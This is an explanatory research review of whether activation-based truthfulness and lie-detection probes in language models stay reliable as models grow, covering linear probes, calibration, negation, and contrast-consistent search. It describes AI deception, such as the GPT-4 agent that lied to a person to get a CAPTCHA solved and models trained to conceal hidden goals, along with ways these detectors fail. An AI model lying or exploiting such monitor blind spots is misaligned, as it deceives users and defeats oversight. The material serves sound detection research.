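# Whether truthfulness probes in language models remain reliable as models grow more capable

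## What a truthfulness probe measures

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input and outputs a score for whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers build these probes mainly because they hope to catch AI systems that say one thing while holding another to be true, which is hard to detect from a model's words. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, cite a case that OpenAI documented, in which an agent built on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment, after writing in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot. The notes revealed the lie in that case, but a probe would have to detect it from the model's internal activity alone.

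Whether probes remain reliable as models become more capable depends partly on what their scores measure, which is harder to determine than it seems.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use the example "Mike Trout plays for the" in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which splits into five tokens. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (60 in LLaMA 30b, the Meta model they studied). Each layer recomputes every token's list from that token's previous list and those of the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model uses the last token's activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. In this example, "Angels" should get a high probability.

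A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", the activation for "round" is the first that can draw on the whole sentence. So if the model computes whether the sentence is true, the result should appear at the end of the sentence, where most probes read.

Marks and Tegmark transplanted activations to find which ones affected whether LLaMA-2-13B labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE. They gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", replaced one activation with its counterpart from a run on "The city of Toronto is in Canada", and measured how far the model shifted towards TRUE. Replacing activations had an effect in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the sentence, and, in late layers, over the last token of the prompt, where the activations already encoded the model's upcoming answer, TRUE or FALSE.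 They applied their probes to the activations over the end of the sentence.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a model trained to predict text would keep track of truth. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts text better if it can tell which kind it is reading. During training, the paper's one-layer toy model first memorised facts and only much later learned to separate true from false cleanly.

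### A linear probe in numbers

The simplest probe, and the most common, is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an activation contained only two numbers instead of thousands, and the probe's training had produced weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. For "The Earth orbits the Sun", the model's activation at the last token is (2.0, 0.5). The sum is 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.88. For "The Sun orbits the Earth", the activation is (0.2, 1.2), the sum is 0.3 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −1.4, and the score is 0.20.

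The pair of weights (1.5, −1) also defines a direction in the plane of possible activations. Moving an activation in this direction raises its score, while moving it at right angles leaves the score unchanged. When the activations for true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction. Probing methods differ mostly in how they find it.

Suppose we put the same two sentences in a chat format that subtracts 1 from the first number of every activation. Both sums drop by 1.5, and the scores become 0.62 and 0.05. The true sentence still scores higher than the false one, but it now falls below a threshold of 0.8. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that chat formatting shifted their probes' absolute scores, so they reported differences between groups of statements instead.

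The probe's output of 0.88 is not necessarily the model's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training penalises the probe, not the model, for the probe's errors. They compare the probe to someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are good and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they do not express what he thinks.

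### Four things a score could track

People do have preferences about how they take in information, but the claim "Individuals learn better when they receive information in their preferred learning style" is a myth, as *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* explains. Most teachers believe it. In the survey behind *Neuromyths in Education*, 93% of British and 96% of Dutch teachers got this item wrong. The belief is also common outside teaching. *Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) found that its sample of the American public endorsed an average of 68% of a set of classic brain myths, and the learning styles myth was one of the two most popular.

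The claim is therefore false but widely believed, so it helps distinguish four things that a probe's score could track. The table shows the verdict on the claim according to each of them for two hypothetical models, one well informed and one that learned the myth from its training text.

| Situation | The truth | The model's belief | What people generally believe | What the model is about to say |
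|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed model, neutral question | false | false | true | false |
| Well-informed model, told to play a learning-styles coach | false | false | true | true |
| Misinformed model, neutral question | false | true | true | true |
| Misinformed model, told to answer wrongly | false | true | true | false |

No two columns match in every row, so testing a probe in all four situations would show which column it follows. The columns all agree on "Paris is in France", asked neutrally, and researchers mostly train probes on statements like that because they need labels nobody disputes. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". They could rule out the likelihood of the text, which sometimes differs from truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest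 probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false.

Common opinion is one of many properties a probe might track instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list others that would have scored well on their data, including "true and easily verified online" and "believed by person X". Person X could be a character the model is playing or a human observer whose conclusions the model can predict. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) likewise warns that a probe may track how someone mentioned in the text would judge the sentence.

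The possibility in the last column also remains open. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers, froze it, and applied it to the same questions after the user had sent another message. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the probe's score moved with whichever answer the model kept. This would happen if the probe detected the answer the model was about to give, or if the model had really changed its mind, and the result does not distinguish between the two.

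To catch lies, a probe needs to measure what the model believes. It reads only the model's activations, so it cannot recover a fact they don't encode. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) gives some evidence that probes trained on true and false statements lean towards measuring belief. The probes' scores on a model's own answers helped predict whether the model would retract an answer.

### What counts as a lie

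In what follows, a lie is a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses this definition, which does not require an intent to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty under pressure, also requires that the speaker wants the listener to accept the statement.

Neither version counts honest mistakes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a model that gets an event wrong because its training data ends too early. The model is mistaken, so a lie detector should not flag it. *Truthful AI* (2021) points out that a deluded system could therefore make many false statements without being flagged.

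Under this definition, a true statement can also be a lie. In the table's last row, the misinformed model correctly denies the learning-styles claim, but it is lying because it believes the claim. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) also counts a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false but it happens to be true. The paper also describes two models that gave the same denial of the same hidden goal. Only one had been trained to have the goal, so only that one was lying. The definition excludes misleading a listener with statements the speaker believes. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models do this reliably and that truth probes can miss it.

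All of this requires a way to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a fact if the conversation clearly establishes it, the model states it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues sample five answers from the model in its ordinary assistant role, with no incentive to lie, and look for a consistent stance. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a more mechanical label, based on whether the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

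These tests can go wrong because a prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. They think its resulting claims about itself should not be called lies. Role-play raises a similar problem. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's flat-earth claims as lies even when it is playing a flat-earther, because they measure against the ordinary assistant's belief. Smith and colleagues consider it an open question whether such claims are lies. The choice affects every accuracy figure, since a probe that tracks the character's belief will look inaccurate if claims are labelled by the assistant's belief but accurate if they are labelled by the character's.

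### Thresholds and false alarms

A probe can be used as a lie detector by applying it to the model's own statements and flagging those with truth scores below a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest answers not flagged, at one fixed threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a lower truth score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

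AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ widely. Suppose a probe gives two lies suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest answers scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a lie with an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.8 flags one lie and neither honest answer, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A threshold of 0.95 flags nothing, so balanced accuracy falls to 0.5, but the AUROC stays at 0.75 because the ranking is unchanged. Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap on models they had trained to conceal something, where one probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52.

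Choosing the threshold is called calibration. Cooney and colleagues ran their probes on ordinary, harmless answers and set the threshold so that 1% of them would be flagged. When they replicated an earlier probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they found that the released code took its threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the detector judged whole answers by their average score. Correcting this cut the share of lies caught in a role-play test from 96% to 73.2%, without changing the direction the probe had learned.

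When lies are rare, even a well-calibrated detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, and a detector catches 75% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. It correctly flags 75 lies but also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about one alarm in fourteen is real, even though its balanced accuracy is 0.87. The false positive rate would have to drop to about 0.075% for true alarms to equal false ones. A team able to check all 1,074 flagged answers closely would still find three quarters of the lies by reading about 1% of the output, but a system that punishes or blocks on every alarm would be wrong most of the time.

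### What it would mean to stay reliable

Activations differ from model to model, so researchers normally train a new probe for each one, and the training recipe has to carry over. This could mean three things, each stricter than the last. The first is that the recipe keeps yielding the same accuracy on the same kind of test. The second is that a threshold set on ordinary answers keeps working on the answers that cause concern, since nobody will have a stock of labelled lies from a new model to tune it on. The third is that the probe keeps tracking the same thing, which can fail even when accuracy holds steady. If a recipe picks up belief in one model and common opinion in the next, a test on capital cities will show no change, and the difference will appear only on claims like the one about learning styles, where belief and common opinion can differ.

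"As models grow" can also refer to either size or capability. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Capability is how well a model performs across tasks, as measured by benchmarks. The two often rise together within one family of models, but a larger model can be less capable than a smaller one from a different family or year. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score that Cooney and colleagues use, Qwen3.5-4B scores 27 with about 4 billion parameters, while the older Llama 3.3 scores 14 with 70 billion. A trend with size is therefore weak evidence about capability unless something else shows that the two are related in the models tested.

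Some researchers expect probes to work better on more capable models, because these models should represent truth more cleanly and across more subjects. Others expect probes to work worse, because more capable models also represent what many different people believe and contain knowledge that no human can label, so a probe has more signals to pick up other than the model's own belief.

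## Probes trained on labelled statements, and how far they carry over

A probe's training examples mostly determine which of these signals it picks up. The most direct way to build a probe is to collect labelled examples, record the model's activations on them, and fit a classifier to those activations. Researchers have developed four main methods of this kind, which differ in their examples, the token and layer they read, the classifier, and how they set a threshold.

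### True and false statements

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected true and false sentences on six topics and ran them through two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They saved the activations at each sentence's last token and used them to build separate classifiers for layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so memorising facts about the training topics would not have helped.

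*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, followed by a logistic output. Such a network can draw a curved boundary between true and false sentences, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model has a single truth direction. A linear probe tests for such a direction and is usually trained by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights and the constant to reduce a total penalty of −log(score) for every true statement and −log(1 − score) for every false one. A true statement that scores 0.88 adds 0.13 to the penalty and one that scores 0.20 adds 1.61, so the statements the probe gets wrong have the most influence on the weights.

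Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method that needs no such optimisation. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺) and of the false ones (μ⁻) and takes the difference as the truth direction:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, score = σ(θ · x)

They subtract the overall average from the activations beforehand, so that an activation halfway between the two groups scores 0.5.

Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions. Suppose that activations consist of two numbers and vary with topic as well as truth. On one topic, the true statement's activation is (3, 2) and the false one's is (1, 2). On another, they are (−1, −2) and (−3, −2). The averages are (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference in means is (2, 0). Adding it to either false statement's activation gives the activation of the true statement on the same topic. Logistic regression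 finds a direction proportional to (1, −1), which cancels out the topic and gives both true statements a score of 1 and both false ones −1. With a threshold of zero, it classifies all four correctly, while the difference in means misclassifies two, since the true statement at (−1, −2) scores −2 and the false one at (1, 2) scores 2.

Marks and Tegmark adjust the probe direction θ for how activations vary within the true and false groups when they test it on new statements of the same kind as the training data. The adjusted probe is σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the activation and Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups. With unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, logistic regression finds the same direction as the adjusted probe. Marks and Tegmark don't make this adjustment for other kinds of statement.

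Marks and Tegmark tested how strongly probe directions influence a model's answers by adding them to the activations over the end of false statements about Spanish words. They measured how far the model moved from FALSE towards TRUE, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the uncorrected difference-in-means direction from statements about cities scored 0.77, while the logistic regression direction from the same statements scored 0.13, although both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two scores were nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.55 respectively.

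One control in the same study suggests that a direction can have this much influence without being the one the model uses for truth. The control direction was computed from non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. It did worse than chance at classifying some sets of statements, yet it moved LLaMA-2-13B's answers by 0.70. This may be partly because the true statements in the Spanish set are nearly always also the more probable ones.

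Multiple-choice questions allow a tighter comparison than separate statements, because the question stays the same and only the answer changes. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the correct one, then averages this difference over many questions to get a direction. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly when it is honest, so the labels reflect the model's knowledge. For a new question, it treats the option whose activation lies furthest along this direction as the one the model recognises as correct.

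In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same formula with fifty labelled questions, reading the last token of the answer about two thirds of the way through the model. They also tried subtracting the activation for the question with no answer, instead of the activation for a wrong answer. These differences were more consistent from question to question, but almost useless. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, this version picked the right answer for Gemma-2-2B 27.6% of the time, against 66.5% for the version that subtracts wrong answers. It had mostly captured the presence of an answer, right or wrong.

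### Honest and dishonest instructions

A probe trained on statements measures how the model represents a sentence that someone else wrote. To detect a model's own lies, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe in 2025 on instructions instead. According to Cooney and colleagues, who call it the Apollo probe, each training text appears twice, once after a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that encourages honesty and once after one that encourages deception. The texts are sentences from Azaria and Mitchell's collection with the last five words cut off, and the probe trains on the last five remaining tokens at a single layer.

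Cutting off the ending usually removes the part that would make the sentence true or false, so the probe learns to distinguish a model told to deceive from one told to be honest before either has asserted anything. A finished answer's score is the average of the probe's scores across all its tokens, excluding any reasoning before the answer. The threshold is the value that would flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests.

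The calibration error that had inflated this probe's reported catch rate to 96% was in that last step. The released code pooled the tokens of all the Alpaca answers and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. Pooling gives a 300-token answer a hundred times the weight of a 3-token answer, although each can cause only one false alarm. If short, harmless answers tend to have high average scores, the threshold will be too low. The result is consistent with this. The corrected threshold catches fewer lies, so it must be higher than the original, which therefore flagged more than the intended 1% of harmless answers. Cooney and colleagues add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that a small change such as using a different layer could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

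Other probes have the same weakness. *AgentDecept* (2026) recorded AI agents built on Google's Gemini as they worked under pressure, then replayed the recordings through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations for signs of falsification. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it detected 56.8% of the falsifying runs at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at a 1% rate. It also could not have measured the agent's beliefs directly, because the activations came from a different model.

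Cooney and colleagues tested the instruction probe on a new set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through role-play, pressure or direct instruction. They trained a new probe for each of 31 open-weight models. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across the models, with a median of 0.84.

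More varied training data did not help overall. Replacing the original training texts with a broader collection lowered the median to 0.81. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B, so a developer could not safely assume that the best training set for one release would also be the best for the next.

### Follow-up questions

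In the two remaining recipes, researchers question the model after it has answered. In the more direct one, they ask whether it lied and probe its activation at the reply. Earlier researchers had applied probes trained on other text to follow-up questions, but Cooney and colleagues trained theirs on the follow-up.

The training questions ask which country a famous city is in. System prompts tell the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. After each answer, the model is asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and must reply yes or no. The dataset includes only questions that the model can answer correctly, and it excludes honest answers followed by a false confession. Mixing confessions with denials matters because a model that doubles down gives the same "no" as an honest one, so to tell them apart the probe has to use something in the activation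 besides the word the model is about to produce.

This probe reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on Varied Deception. Asking "Were you being honest with that response?" or "Was the answer you just gave truthful?" lowered the median only to 0.79, but accuracy changed more for some models. It fell from 0.87 to 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the honesty question and rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for Gemma 2 9B with the truthfulness question.

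The other method does not use activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a logistic regression on the answers. Of the questions, 24 concerned lying (such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?"), ten were factual, and 14 had no clear answer (such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?"). The researchers reset the conversation before each question so that one answer would not influence the next.

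*I don't find the lie detection results that surprising*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives figures that help explain why this can work. When asked on one dataset whether their previous statement was accurate, lying models answered yes 73% of the time and honest models 95%. By these figures, an honest model is only 1.3 times as likely as a lying one to answer yes, though the author calls a yes "strong evidence of honesty". A no is much more informative, since a lying model is 5.4 times as likely to give it. If four independent questions had these rates, two noes and two yeses would multiply the odds of a lie by about 17. Logistic regression combines evidence in this way by adding up a weight for each answer, and it can use any question that liars and honest models tend to answer differently, even a nonsensical one.

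Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier on lies they had instructed GPT-3.5 to tell. Without retraining, it also worked to some extent on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, on answers that flattered a user's mistaken opinion, and on lies in a sales role-play. The researchers did not expect such broad transfer and do not fully understand it. Cooney and colleagues report that the classifier's AUROC was 0.76 on lies told to achieve a goal, and that the original work found no effective way to set a threshold.

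Cooney and colleagues therefore rebuilt the method. They trained a separate classifier for each model, replaced the yes-or-no answers with the difference between the log-probabilities of yes and no, and set the threshold using Alpaca answers. The median balanced accuracy on Varied Deception was 0.81. When they gave the classifier the activations at each reply instead of the log-probabilities, the median fell to 0.76. Activations contain more information than the answers the model computes from them, but a classifier with limited training data isn't necessarily more accurate when trained on them.

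### Negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifiers on new topics, but not on new kinds of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifiers failed to generalise in very basic ways, including to statements containing "not". A classifier that can judge "Paris is in France" but not "Paris is not in France" has probably learned something other than truth.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe could be detecting how closely the words in a statement are associated, rather than whether the statement is true. In simple positive statements, the two are correlated, since "Paris" appears with "France" more often than with "Canada". Negation breaks this correlation, because "Paris is not in France" contains closely associated words but is false.

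A little arithmetic shows the consequences. Suppose that truth shifts an activation by t and association shifts it by a. Among positive statements, the difference between the true and false averages is t + a. Among negated statements it is t − a, because there the true statements contain the less associated words. A probe trained only on positive statements uses the direction t + a, so on negated statements it separates true from false by

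(t + a) · (t − a) = |t|² − |a|²

The probe still works if the shift for truth is larger than the shift for association. If the two are equal, it does no better than chance, and if the shift for association is larger, it ranks false statements above true ones. With t = (1, 0) and a = (0, 2), for example, the result is 1 − 4 = −3, so the ranking is reversed.

Marks and Tegmark found that, in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were roughly at right angles by layer 12 and aligned in later layers. The same probe could therefore fail or succeed on negated statements depending on the layer it read.

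One possible remedy is to train on equal numbers of positive and negated statements, because averaging t + a and t − a leaves t. A probe with separate directions for t and a can represent both truth and the effect of negation in a two-dimensional plane. In Marks and Tegmark's tests, adding negated city statements to the training data improved accuracy, mostly on other negated statements. Similarly, their probes trained on both "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" scored above 95% on statements about Spanish words in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B.

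This remedy works only for properties whose link with truth reverses between the two halves of the training data. It does not remove common opinion, because most people accept "Paris is in France" and reject "Paris is not in France". Opinion therefore matches truth in both halves and remains in the average.

### Other tasks, formats and kinds of lie

Armstrong and colleagues tested how well a direction found on ARC-Challenge transfers to other benchmarks in three small models. They used it to choose answers in school subjects from the MMLU exam collection; in HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a text; and in TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer whose wording had the highest probability under the model.

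| Test | Direction from | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | ARC-Challenge | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | ARC-Challenge | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | ARC-Challenge | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

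The direction from science questions also helped with history, so it was not simply tracking scientific vocabulary. It made results worse on HellaSwag, where the correct answer is plausible rather than factual. The gap between the two TruthfulQA rows is more worrying for truthfulness probes, because TruthfulQA asks about facts. In the Qwen and Llama models, the directions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles. If each model had a single general truth direction, the two should have pointed in similar directions.

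A change of format alone can remove the benefit. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the ARC-Challenge direction to choose among them. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's most probable answer. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the failure to answer length. The direction came from short answers such as "Photosynthesis", while the model wrote whole sentences, whose last tokens have different activations.

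Wording also matters within a single format. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) chose the layer that worked best on the original statements, then tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier at that layer on transformed versions. It measured how unusual these versions were using perplexity, which reflects how improbable a text is under a model, and concluded that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance.

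Lies and honest answers often differ in wording, which also complicates lie detection. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested a direction meant to capture what a model knows. The direction scored 0.865 on one set of lies, but removing the part that reflected wording lowered the score to 0.349, which is worse than guessing. On a subset in which the lies and honest denials used identical text, the direction scored 0.793 without depending on wording. However, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the direction might have tracked the question rather than the model's knowledge. A supervised probe scored a similar 0.779 on this subset but gave inverted scores on lies about insider trading.

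Cooney and colleagues ran a test with similar controls. They gave Qwen 3.5 27B the user's gender in its system prompt and instructed the model to deny knowing it. For comparison, they asked about things the model did not know, such as the user's age, so both the lies and the honest answers were statements of ignorance. The instruction probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier's was 0.51, no better than guessing. The probe trained on "did you lie?" reached 0.85. The model was prompted to lie, not trained to, so such training cannot explain the first two failures. They arose either because denying knowledge differs from answering a trivia question falsely, or because the lies and honest answers no longer had obvious differences in wording.

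Probes can also fail when the truth always matches the model's answer in their training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answer an ally truthfully and deceive a rival. In one task, the model had to work out a fact from its prompt, for example from the number of items in two queues. A probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either the fact or the answer the model was about to give, because the two were always the same. Outside those conversations, the probe's score dropped as low as 0.374.

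In the same paper, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation, using two of four prompt templates with Gemma 9B, reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on the other two templates from layer 28 onwards. The information had therefore remained in the activations, and the first probe had learned the wrong signal because its training data was ally-only. It is encouraging that such a simple change worked, but the change requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, which developers may not have for a new model.

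### Whether a probe reads more than the output shows

Even a probe that transfers well is useful only if it adds information beyond the model's output. A fair test compares the probe with the model's next-token probabilities as well as its answer.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong and colleagues reported large gains over output probabilities. On TruthfulQA, their direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4%. The direction had an AUROC of 0.693 for judging single answers to ARC-Challenge questions with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.578 for the probability of the answer's wording. They concluded that the models contained more information about correctness than their outputs used.

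However, the comparison put the baseline at a disadvantage. The baseline scored each option by the average log-probability of its wording, given only the question. An unusual phrase can score badly this way even if the model would choose it from a list. The direction was also fitted using fifty labelled examples, while the baseline used none. Some of the apparently hidden knowledge might therefore have appeared in the model's output if the prompt had listed the options and asked for a letter.

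*Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) reports a more extreme case of a weak baseline. A software library estimated three Qwen3 models' confidence by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", but at a position in the text where the models almost never produce either word. On MMLU questions, the median combined probability of the two words was at most about one in eight billion, and the resulting confidence scores did no better than chance at identifying correct answers. Ending the prompt with "The possible answer is (" and comparing the letters A and B raised the average AUROC by 0.129. A probe would therefore have shown a much larger advantage over the library's scores than over the corrected ones.

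A badly placed threshold can produce the same illusion. Suppose a model's preference for YES over NO is 5 for every supported claim and 4 for every unsupported one. It always answers YES, so its answers don't distinguish the two kinds of claim, but moving the threshold from 0 to 4.5 separates them perfectly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that misplaced thresholds accounted for most of the advantage of probes in its experiments. In one setting, the model preferred YES on every trial, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell steadily as the threshold moved further from where it should have been, and correcting the threshold alone removed most of the differences between models. The paper also found a small amount of knowledge that really was missing from the output.

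Two other studies measured how much activations add to what the output already shows. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined activations with an output-based detector, which raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. The gain was 0.004 or less on a task about whether identifiers existed in a database, partly because the output-based detector was already close to perfect.

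*Revealing economic facts* (2025) fits least well with these results. It trained linear models on language models' activations to estimate economic statistics, using only a few dozen labelled examples. The linear models' estimates were often more accurate than the language models' written answers, especially for less common statistics, in language models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Activations may help rank a region by wealth even when the language model cannot produce an exact figure. But the comparison was with written answers, so it doesn't show how much of this information the output probabilities also contained.

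Most of these studies concern mistakes, and lies may be different. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used activations to predict whether a model's answer would be correct, and did at most about 3 percentage points better than predictions from features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. The paper points out that correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so a model need not represent it. But the model itself decides whether to refuse a question or make up an answer, so its activations must encode that decision somewhere. Lying is more like refusal, because a lying model has the information that its answer contradicts. Its output probabilities may also favour the lie, which makes them much less reliable for detecting lies than for detecting honest mistakes.

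## Using logical consistency in place of labels

Every probe described so far depends on labels, so someone has to know the right answers. People can label statements about capital cities or school science, but not whether a long program contains a flaw that every reviewer has missed. Questions like this are also the ones on which people would most like to know what a more capable model believes.

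Poor labels can be worse than none, because a probe trained on people's mistakes can learn to predict those mistakes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators were right 53.8% of the time on the training examples and 60% of the time on the test examples, while a Llama model trained on correct labels reached about 80%. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that even where people know the facts, they have no well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows, as opposed to what they think it knows.

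Logical consistency can partly replace labels. Someone who cannot tell whether a program contains a flaw still knows that "it does" and "it doesn't" cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used this rule as a training signal in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, expecting that few features in a model other than truth would obey it.

### Contrast-consistent search step by step

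Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from a set of yes-or-no questions and writes each one twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻, and together they form a contrast pair. One half of each pair is true, but CCS uses no labels to identify which. It runs both halves through the model and saves the activation φ at the last token of each.

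The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only this word would give the two halves opposite scores and look perfectly consistent. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts (μ⁺) from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺, φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

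Suppose one number in the activation is 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and 1 for texts ending in "No", and the model adds 0.5 if the text is true and subtracts 0.5 if it is false. If half of the correct answers are yes, the averages for the two groups are 5 and 1. Subtracting each group's average from its texts leaves 0.5 for every true text and −0.5 for every false one. If all the correct answers are yes, the averages are 5.5 and 0.5, and the same subtraction leaves zero for every text. Normalisation can therefore remove the difference between true and false texts, along with the effect of the final word, when the questions are unbalanced.

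CCS then fits a linear probe, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), by minimising the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = (p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

confidence loss = min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

If the probe gives the "Yes" text a score of 0.9 and the "No" text a score of 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. If it scores both at 0.5, the consistency loss is zero but the confidence loss is 0.5² = 0.25, for a total of 0.25. Both losses are needed because a probe could reduce either one to zero without distinguishing true from false, by scoring every text 0.5 for the consistency loss or 0 for the confidence loss.

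To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). In the example this gives 0.85, so the answer is yes. But a probe that gave the "Yes" text 0.2 and the "No" text 0.9 would have the same loss of 0.05 and give the opposite answer. Minimizing the losses therefore sorts the texts into two groups without establishing which group is true.

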